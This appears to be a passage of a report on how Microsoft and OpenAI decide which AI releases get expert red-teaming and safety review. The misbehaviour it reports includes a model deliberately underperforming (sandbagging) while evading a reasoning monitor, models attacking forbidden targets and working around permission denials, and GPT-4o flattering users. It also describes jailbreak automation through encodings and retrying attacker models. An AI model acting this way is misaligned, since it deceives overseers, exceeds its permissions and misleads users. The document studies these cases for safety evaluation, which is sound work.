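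The Phi developers worked with responsible AI experts to decide when the models were safe enough to release. Sensitive Uses reviewers can also set requirements, so they have more power than advisers. The Responsible AI Council is above them and is led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. In 2023, Microsoft said its governance system let it "convene leadership to make tough calls". Its accounts of the release process don't identify who can refuse a launch over a product team's objections or give the number of launches refused, so it is unclear whether the review before release includes a firm veto.

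### Why the red team automated its work

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that fully manual testing became impractical because Microsoft was building many more AI products and each one could fail in more ways. An assistant that processes images, reads email and runs software, for example, can be attacked through many more routes than a chatbot that accepts only text. Microsoft's red team carried out 67 operations in 2024, so most of the 80 or so in the paper probably took place that year.

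The team's answer was PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, which Microsoft released as free, open-source software in February 2024. It lets testers automate the parts of an attack that they would otherwise repeat by hand. Suppose a product team wants to know whether its writing assistant will produce threatening letters. A test could go as follows:

1. The team writes a few requests for such letters or takes some from PyRIT's prompt collections.
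2. A converter rewrites each request, perhaps in another language or in an encoding such as Base64, in case the assistant's safeguards recognise only plain English.
3. An attack strategy sends the requests. Some strategies use a second AI model, which reads each refusal and tries a new approach.
4. A scorer, which can also be an AI model, judges whether each reply contains a threat.
5. The team repeats the test to estimate how often the assistant fails, since the same request can produce different replies.

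A product team can therefore use the specialists' methods without having to wait for the specialists. In April 2025, Microsoft also built PyRIT into Azure AI Foundry, its platform for developing AI applications, so customers can run simulated attacks and get a report.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that automated scoring by AI judges works well for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Microsoft researchers have since identified what the company calls "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in AI judging.

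Automation also affects how much human testing a new version gets. Before releasing its image generator MAI-Image-1 in 2025, Microsoft tested it without filters, then with them, and then with collections of hostile prompts. A separate child safety review found that the model sometimes drew children when nobody had asked for them, for instance for the prompt "people jumping on a trampoline". The developers made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures.

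Microsoft then built an automated testing platform for later models, because relying only on human experts was "neither scalable nor sustainable". MAI-Image-2 started with the same safeguards as its predecessor. People still reviewed more than 2,000 of its images and found only a few potentially harmful ones, all of them ambiguous. The company judged the risk low and kept the existing safeguards.

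### What people still judge

Bullwinkel and colleagues think people should decide which risks matter most, design attacks that combine several weaknesses, and define new kinds of harm. They also rely on subject experts to judge answers that neither the red team nor an AI model can assess.

Other judgements depend on language and culture. The red team tested Phi-3.5 in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and the model's refusals carried over surprisingly well to languages in which it had received no safety training. But the team doesn't assume this holds for languages with less training data. Testers also need to know what counts as harmful in a particular place, which a translated English test may not cover.

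The team also tests how chatbots respond to people in distress, such as someone who is grieving or talks about self-harm. Testers pose as these users in long conversations and judge how the replies might affect a real person. The red team is working on guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines include examples of acceptable and risky replies because testers may disagree about when a sympathetic reply becomes bad advice.

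In one of the paper's case studies, testers checked an image generator for gender bias. They wrote prompts about everyday situations without giving anyone's gender. One prompt described a secretary standing and talking to a seated boss in a conference room. The testers submitted each prompt 50 times and recorded the apparent gender of the people in every picture.

The harm they tested for was stereotyping. Microsoft's summary of the paper gives the example of a model that shows only women as secretaries and only men as bosses. A single picture of a female secretary doesn't show bias, because some secretaries are women. The testers needed many pictures of each scene to see whether the same pattern kept recurring.

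Fifty pictures are enough to detect a strong bias but not a slight one. If a model showed secretaries as women half the time, a sample of 50 would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A result of 48 women out of 50 would clearly show a bias, while 29 out of 50 could easily be chance. The paper doesn't report the proportions the testers found, so readers can't tell how strong the bias was.

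This harm can occur without an attack on the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker works to produce it. A red team of only hackers might miss the accidental cases.

### The safety board shared with OpenAI

Some of Microsoft's most capable products use models from OpenAI. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review those models and established its procedures in 2021. A model that reached a capability threshold agreed by the companies needed a review before its first release or before either company deployed it in a product. Staff gave the board records of the risks they had found, the tests they had run and the safeguards they had added. Microsoft said in 2023 that the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

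Microsoft then did its own safety review of the finished product. Microsoft says that before it added Bing Chat, a GPT-4 chatbot, to its search engine in February 2023, dozens of security and responsible AI experts spent hundreds of hours looking for new risks. They tested the whole search service because a safe answer from the model could still become a problem when combined with material from the web.

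In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, the company acknowledged that a small test had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand.

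Microsoft's earlier statement that the board had reviewed GPT-4 could still be true, since the review may have come after the Indian test. But a review can't protect people who have already used the model. A company can avoid this problem by defining "release" to include any trial with members of the public, however small. Otherwise, a product team may think it needs approval only for the official launch.

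### The External Red Team Alliance

Microsoft also uses outside testers. Over the year covered by its 2026 report, it worked with ten firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red-teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

In July 2026, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). The company argues that no internal team has all the technical, linguistic and regional knowledge needed to test advanced models. For example, a tester in Washington may not recognise an insult in Tamil or a scam common in Nairobi.

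So far, EXTRA has mainly provided research funding. Microsoft has given money to 18 university laboratories on six continents without requiring results or products in return. Some laboratories study how attackers could manipulate AI systems, and others study how AI could help defenders. The research may produce better testing methods, but the funding doesn't require the laboratories to test any Microsoft product before release.

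The other part of EXTRA could affect releases more directly. Microsoft is building a network of researchers, practitioners and regional specialists who can join its red-teaming operations. The announcement doesn't state how many people will take part, what access they will get or which products will require their help. If the network grows, it could ease Microsoft's shortage of in-house experts, but the company would still choose when to call on the network's members.

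### What outsiders cannot check

The system depends on classifying each product correctly. If a team answers a question wrongly, or the routing rules overlook a risk, the product may get only the team's own tests and never reach the AI Red Team. Microsoft has added quality checks to the routing process, but its report doesn't include the questions or the error rate.

The company could estimate that error rate with a random sample. Suppose 2,000 products are in the lower class and specialists reclassify 100 of them from scratch. If they find no mistakes, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3%, by the same rule that applies to a clean series of tests, so as many as 60 products could still be in the wrong class. Checking 600 products without finding a mistake would lower the limit to about ten products. In either case, people would have to agree on the correct class for each product checked.

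Published case studies can't replace such a sample, because Microsoft chooses which ones to publish. Its 2026 accounts of Cowork, Copilot Health and the two image models all end with a release. They show what the process looks like when it works, but nothing about products that Microsoft cancelled or should have tested more thoroughly.

In early 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot was certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. An independent body confirmed that Microsoft had suitable processes for managing the product's risks. The certification is useful evidence about the company's procedures, but it doesn't show how many other products were in the wrong risk class.

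Outsiders sometimes find faults after release. Independent researchers discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in a customer's audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it. The researchers could find the flaw because they had access to the product, but they had no comparable way to examine Microsoft's decisions about testing it.

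## OpenAI: automated tests for every covered model, experts for some

OpenAI releases far fewer products than Microsoft, but a single OpenAI model can raise questions in biology, cybersecurity and a dozen other fields. The company now runs automated tests on every model its safety rules cover and uses the results to help decide which models need expert testing. While preparing GPT-4 in 2022, it had no published procedure of this kind and asked experts in many fields to try the model.

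### The GPT-4 campaign

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, and released the model the following March. According to the *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), more than 50 experts took part. Some specialised in severe dangers such as biological weapons, nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, while others worked in law, education, economics or health care.

Murgia (2023) reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team* that testers each spent 10 to 40 hours over several months, and that most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. On those terms, fifty people would have worked 500 to 2,000 hours in total, for at most $200,000 in fees.

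In one experiment, GPT-4 had access to tools that search scientific papers and chemical suppliers. The system looked for a compound that resembled a known drug and that anyone could buy. The published example used a leukaemia drug, but the same steps could help someone find a substitute for a restricted chemical. OpenAI collected more training data to teach GPT-4 to refuse requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals.

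The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. It found early versions ineffective at this but didn't have access to the final version. OpenAI acknowledged that its experts mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, so they may have missed harms that would be obvious elsewhere.

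The campaign gave OpenAI a method but no rule for when to use it again. A company can assemble fifty experts for a flagship model every year or two, but by 2025 OpenAI was releasing improved models much more often, because new training methods could add abilities with less training than before.

### Which releases the framework covers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's procedure for deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. The second version, dated 15 April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

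Much of the GPT-4 campaign would therefore fall outside the framework. OpenAI can still ask lawyers or psychologists to test a model, but the framework doesn't require it. In 2025, the company removed persuasion from the framework, and it now handles political manipulation mainly through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

A release needs review under the framework if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the resulting risk. A Safeguards Report describes the protections for a deployment and the evidence that they work. The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially extend what AI can do (even if only OpenAI's staff use them), and major changes to an existing model's deployment, such as publishing its weights.

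Smaller updates count only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. OpenAI applies a similar rule to models made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's answers), fine-tuning (giving a model extra training) or quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely). If the original model was below the High threshold, the new one ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe its abilities have increased significantly.

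This is a sensible way to save expert time, because a distilled or compressed model is usually weaker than the original. But someone still has to spot the exceptions, and there is less evidence to go on when a model skips the full tests. GPT-4.1 and an update to GPT-4o led to a public dispute in 2025 over how much testing a lesser release needs.

The exemption doesn't apply to models derived from one that has reached High. They can still avoid a new review if an existing Safeguards Report covers their risks. For this reason, OpenAI expects that most deployments may need few new safeguards and little new stress-testing.

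In September 2026, for example, OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, and described them in an appendix to Astra's system card. An always-on agent could count as a significant new product or just another way to use Astra. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a release, a committee called the Safety Advisory Group decides.

### From a test score to a release decision

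OpenAI runs automated tests of skills, which it calls Scalable Evaluations, on every covered model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. To find out what a determined attacker could achieve, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using its most capable settings and the best available supporting software.

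Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. The Group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, it can conclude that the model hasn't crossed a threshold and recommend no further action. If it needs more evidence, it can recommend a Deep Dive, which may include expert red-teaming, tests by an outside organisation or a laboratory study.

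The Group considers how reliable the tests were as well as the scores. A model could exceed an indicative threshold on a flawed test and still stay below High, or fall just short of the threshold and raise enough concern to prompt a Deep Dive.

If a model crosses a capability threshold, the Group also reviews the Safeguards Report. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or propose changes such as restricting who gets access. It also considers rival models. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but it must say so publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

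The Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the Group's participation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, predicts that OpenAI will do whatever its leadership wants and that the Group and the board would probably fail to stop it. The board has the formal power to overrule management, but to prevent a release it would have to learn of the problem and act before the launch.

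### What High and Critical require

The framework has two capability thresholds in each area.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
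| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards against misuse before release, as well as stronger security against theft. If it reaches High in cybersecurity, it also needs protection against its own misbehaviour before large numbers of staff can use it. A model that reaches High only in self-improvement needs just the stronger security.

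A model with Critical ability requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The 2025 framework doesn't specify what those safeguards must achieve, and it requires OpenAI to halt further development until it defines that standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical ability.

Under these definitions, experts can agree on what a model can do and still disagree about its tier. According to the critique, High in biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a weapon or enabling all of them. The requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk is just as vague, because OpenAI doesn't say how much risk may remain.

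### When automated tests miss an ability

OpenAI calls in experts mainly when automated results suggest a problem or the Group doubts those results. If an automated test misses a dangerous ability, the experts who might have found it may never test the model.

Suppose the automated tests catch 90% of the models that have crossed a threshold, and experts examine only the models the tests catch. Out of 100 models that have crossed the threshold, 10 would never reach an expert. Hiring better experts wouldn't help find those 10, because the experts would still see only the other 90. If OpenAI also sent experts a random quarter of the models that passed the automated tests, and the experts caught 90% of the over-threshold models they examined, they would find about two of the 10.

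OpenAI uses periodic Deep Dives to check that the automated tests work. This could expose a faulty test before many models pass it, particularly if experts also examine models that scored low. But the framework sets no interval between Deep Dives and doesn't require one for models that pass, though the Group can order one.

Experts also contribute earlier, by helping to write the automated tests. Virologists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote one of OpenAI's biology tests. But such tests cover only the abilities their writers thought of, and some stop being useful once most models do well on them.

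A model that has an ability can also score below a test's threshold by chance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a 108-question test on errors in laboratory protocols. The indicative threshold is 54%, the 80th-percentile score among 19 scientists with doctorates.

Suppose a model could correctly answer 58% of all possible questions of this kind. On a random set of 108, its score would have a standard error of √(0.58 × 0.42 / 108), or about 4.8 percentage points, so it would have roughly a one-in-five chance of scoring below 54%. If the threshold for calling in experts were 45% instead, the chance of scoring below it would be about 0.3%, but the experts would also have to examine more models that turned out to be harmless.

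The critique recommends such a safety buffer because better prompting or better tests might reveal more ability than the first tests did. The Preparedness Framework acknowledges its results are a lower bound on what a model can do, but it sets no numerical buffer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal duties, promises "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't give their size either. It adds reviews of model reports every six months and lighter tests between full assessments.

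OpenAI could skip outside testing without breaking its framework, because it decides whether the conditions for that testing apply. If it decides that a release needs deeper capability testing, it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". It will have outsiders test the safeguards if it thinks the release warrants it and good testers are available. The earlier version of the framework promised that qualified third parties would audit the test results. The critique says OpenAI ignored that commitment and calls the new wording "weaker but more honest".

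### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, was the first release that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. It could browse the web, run software and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI had begun preparing a month earlier, as its models approached the threshold, by strengthening safeguards, expanding tests and working with outside experts.

The company said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the High safeguards because it couldn't rule this out. This is a good use of scarce expertise because experts could start testing the safeguards immediately, whereas proving that novices could make a weapon with the agent's help might have taken a long laboratory trial.

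OpenAI took the same precaution with the reasoning version of GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), more than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 9,000 hours on the model. That averages about 22 hours each, which is within the range Murgia reported for GPT-4. The effort grew mainly because OpenAI recruited about eight times as many people.

The work covered jailbreaks, biological weapons, the planning of violent attacks and prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document hijack a model. OpenAI tested the model during development, through its API and inside ChatGPT. Each campaign tested a specific hypothesis about the model's safety, which made the results easier to compare than those of an open-ended search.

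For the work on violent attacks, OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement. They compared answers from GPT-5 and an older model, o3, without knowing which was which, and judged GPT-5's answer safer about 65% of the time. This kept testers from favouring the new model because of its name. But the comparison measured only which answer was safer, so both answers in a pair could still have been dangerous.

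### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. In the same assessment, OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry and found it below High in self-improvement.

The cybersecurity decision shows why a perfect benchmark score may not be enough. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

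The Critical definition requires more than skill with known flaws, so OpenAI also ran expert-led assessments against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra's attack on the browser let it run commands on the underlying computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary account into one with full control. These results were much closer than a benchmark score to the attacks the framework describes.

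The biology assessment relied more on scores. OpenAI ran four automated tests of the practical laboratory knowledge that it considers a main obstacle for novices, alongside red-teaming, outside tests and earlier laboratory studies. The system card gives these results for three of them:

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
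| Solving problems in virology experiments | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge usually learned in the laboratory | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

Astra also exceeded the threshold on the fourth test, so OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. The company thinks two of the three tests Astra passed may have become too easy to be useful and is considering retiring them.

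Whether Astra passed the 60-question test depended on how OpenAI handled refusals. Astra's score was equivalent to 38 correct answers, well short of the 48 needed. OpenAI counted 16 refusals or partial answers as correct, which raised the score to the equivalent of 54. This avoids mistaking a refusal for ignorance, but it doesn't show how many of those questions Astra could have answered. Testing a version that didn't refuse, as the framework envisages, would have measured Astra's knowledge better.

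OpenAI used another four tests, three of them new, to decide whether Astra had reached Critical in biology. One tested whether it could predict which coronaviruses could enter which cells. Astra stayed below the Critical threshold on all four, which OpenAI gave as its reason for not treating the model as Critical. The tests measure biological design, which OpenAI regards as only one of several obstacles to creating a new threat. Another is coming up with the original idea, and an experienced virologist may be better placed to assess whether a model can do that. SecureBio, which has that kind of expertise, had only four business days with the model.

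Low scores are also less reassuring if a model can underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When researchers also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of those given by GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

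The experiment doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging if the model tried it. Counting refusals as correct wouldn't solve this, since a sandbagging model can give wrong answers instead. The framework suggests finding a way to draw out the model's full ability or using a cautious upper estimate. Experts who examine how a model reaches its answers might also notice signs of sandbagging, but OpenAI would first have to send them a model whose scores looked safe.

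The Critical finding also tested the rule on halting development. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened security. On 7 August, OpenAI said Astra might be Critical. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released the model two days later.

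OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that many of Astra's training and testing jobs remained paused until they met stricter security rules, while those that already met the rules continued. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It later concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release under the framework.

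OpenAI had therefore slowed development considerably without stopping all of it. This satisfied the rule only if the company had defined adequate Critical safeguards before the work continued. OpenAI described many of its new protections publicly, but it doesn't appear to have published the updated framework it had expected to finish before reaching this level. Outsiders therefore have no Critical standard, written in advance, to compare its actions with.

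### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In late September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the release (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits on what it was allowed to do. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

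OpenAI's published tests for the original Astra show how a developer can check for this kind of behaviour. In one test, the model received an extremely difficult hacking problem on a system that also contained an easier target outside the assignment. A well-behaved model should leave that target alone, however often it fails at the assigned task. With its cyber safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra never attacked it.

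Another test gave the model an ordinary office task with an obstacle, such as a message denying it permission to open a file. Astra, which OpenAI considered fit for release, tried to get around the restriction in 19% of attempts, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI had removed protections that would probably have stopped many of the workarounds.

The standard for GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore hard to judge from outside. Its failures may have been more frequent than the original Astra's, or more serious, or OpenAI may have raised its standards in the meantime. If OpenAI published each model's failure rate and the highest rate it would accept, readers could tell these explanations apart.

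The decision also differs from the framework's usual process. The automated tests and Deep Dives described in 2025 mainly measure whether a model can do something dangerous. GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was its behaviour, which OpenAI's internal tests revealed, according to the press reports. A virologist or a specialist in attacking browsers might not have found it. The company's own engineers can more easily set up realistic office work and run thousands of attempts, although outsiders could still check whether the tests were fair.

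### Whether OpenAI has replaced the framework

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a replacement for the Preparedness Framework by mid-November 2026, though it has supplemented it substantially. In May, OpenAI (2026) said the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company said it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework to cover training as well as release. In September, it used the framework to classify Astra.

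OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to document their safety argument before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to turn these practices into formal rules.

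By November, OpenAI required a safety review when a model moved from research to staff use, and another when it moved from staff use to release. It had already introduced alignment tests that could block staff from using Astra. A model with Critical cybersecurity ability can cause harm while it is still inside the company, so testing only before release can come too late. These changes address that weakness and create more points at which OpenAI could call in experts. However, the company says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions.

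It is also unclear how OpenAI has reorganised the staff who do this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

Outside organisations may get a larger role. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to let four of them examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The 2025 framework still lets OpenAI decide which releases outsiders test.

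## Disputed releases of 2025: short tests, minor updates and experimental models

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI and Google each had to defend decisions about how much testing or documentation a release needed. A company can get such a decision wrong by putting a release in a class that gets too little scrutiny, by giving testers too little time, by having them test a different version from the one it releases, or by overriding their findings.

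### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and GPT-4o was its default model. OpenAI regularly updated the model's personality and helpfulness, and the update released on 24 and 25 April made it sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

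OpenAI traced the sycophancy to how it had trained the update. Reinforcement learning favours answers that score well on a set of reward signals, and the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI had tested this change and several others separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

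The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed sets of questions | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Spot checks by OpenAI's own experts | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers about subjects such as suicide and health | No reported failure |
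| Severe-risk tests and red-teaming | Potential frontier models; for red-teaming, also risky new kinds of product | None reported |
| A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one among a small group of users | Thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for how models should behave, explicitly discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but it mostly used the results to track progress and didn't usually block a launch over them.

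The spot checks, which OpenAI informally called "vibe checks", were meant to catch what the other tests missed. Experienced model designers talked to each new version. This time they didn't explicitly report sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on those grounds alone, and it chose to launch because the users in the A/B test had responded well.

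By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. To reduce the harm quickly, the company changed the system prompt late that night. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback. It did not mention the testers' doubts until three days later, in a longer account where it called the launch "the wrong call".

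### Why a measurable score beat the testers' doubts

OpenAI could compare the A/B test results with those for the old version, while the testers could offer only an impression. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the spot checks. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that the company released the update too soon.

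The A/B result was also weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings both to train the update and to help judge it. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattering people, the flattery would have raised the ratings. Testing more users would have measured their approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the answers were good for them.

OpenAI's decision is easier to defend if its testers often had vague doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless, since a company that blocked every launch over a complaint about tone might never release anything. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers raised such doubts or how often they were right, so outsiders can't tell how much weight this warning deserved at the time.

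The company could have tested the impression by, for example, having ten testers each read unlabelled answers from the old and new versions and choose the more flattering set. If the versions were equally flattering, nine or more of the ten would choose the new one only about 1% of the time. OpenAI already used a similar method before it released its o3 model that same month. Red-teamers compared several models' unlabelled answers to prompts with images and picked the least safe. Such a comparison takes hours rather than weeks, but someone has to take a vague doubt seriously enough to run it.

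Different experts might also have helped. The testers were model designers, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it hadn't paid enough attention to people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A psychologist might have recognised the same behaviour as a danger to someone in distress rather than a matter of style.

### What OpenAI changed, and whether it kept to the changes

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. Indirect measurements or testers' judgement could be enough to block one, even when A/B results looked good. The company also planned to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to spot checks, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch. It said it had learned that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch", and it promised to announce even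 subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

There is some evidence that OpenAI kept its promise about announcements. In March 2026, its *Model Release Notes* included a small change to the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant, the sort of update it had not announced in advance a year earlier.

The blocking rule is harder to check. The closest public case is GPT-6.1 Astra, a major model that OpenAI delayed because of its behaviour. But internal tests had revealed that problem, and it was potentially much more serious than flattery. The case therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a few testers again felt that something was off while every score looked good. OpenAI doesn't appear to have described such a case, though one may have occurred, since a company has little reason to announce that it cancelled an update nobody was expecting.

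The new rule also leaves the hardest part of the decision to judgement. OpenAI didn't specify how many testers must object, how serious their doubts must be, or who decides when testers and user data disagree, so the same people could follow the rule carefully and still launch.

### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

Ten days before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo told TechCrunch the reason was that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (reproduced in AllSides, 2025). *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports OpenAI's argument that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI released those two models two days after GPT-4.1.

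This is a reasonable argument about severe harm. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini reports that neither model reached High in any of the Preparedness Framework's three areas. If GPT-4.1 was less capable than o3 in all three areas, it was also below High. However, a model can score lower on many benchmarks and still be better at one dangerous skill. OpenAI was also advertising large gains over GPT-4o. Its paid graders compared websites built by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and preferred GPT-4.1's 80% of the time.

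The comparison with o3 also doesn't show whether GPT-4.1's safeguards worked. When GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT in May, VentureBeat reported that it scored 0.96 on a collection of jailbreak attacks written by people but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test. OpenAI's card for o3 reports a score of 0.97 on StrongReject and defines the score as the share of answers that aren't unsafe. If OpenAI scored GPT-4.1 the same way, the model gave unsafe answers to about three-quarters of the StrongReject attacks.

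Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that GPT-4.1 performed as well as GPT-4o across the company's standard safety tests. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT*, he added that it introduced no new ways of interacting with the model and didn't surpass o3 in intelligence. Heidecke's claim and the low StrongReject score could both be accurate if GPT-4o was about as easy to jailbreak, or if he didn't count StrongReject as a standard test. In the first case, GPT-4.1 would be no less safe than GPT-4o, but both models would be easy to jailbreak.

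Outsiders ran their own tests in the meantime. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that the security firm SplxAI found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI sells AI security services, so it had a commercial interest in finding problems. *Anthropic review flags misuse risks in OpenAI GPT-4o and GPT-4.1* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that Anthropic identified misuse risks in the two models in August 2025. Anthropic tested them through the API and cautioned that many of its findings wouldn't carry over to ChatGPT, which can have additional instructions and filters.

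OpenAI may therefore have been right that GPT-4.1 didn't need a full assessment for severe risks, but that didn't justify publishing so little about the model's safeguards, since automated jailbreak tests take little expert time. OpenAI later began publishing such results between launches. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes the company's Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with measures such as how often each model hallucinates and how easily users can jailbreak it. The page makes automated results easier to follow, but it doesn't determine which releases experts should test.

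### Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental release

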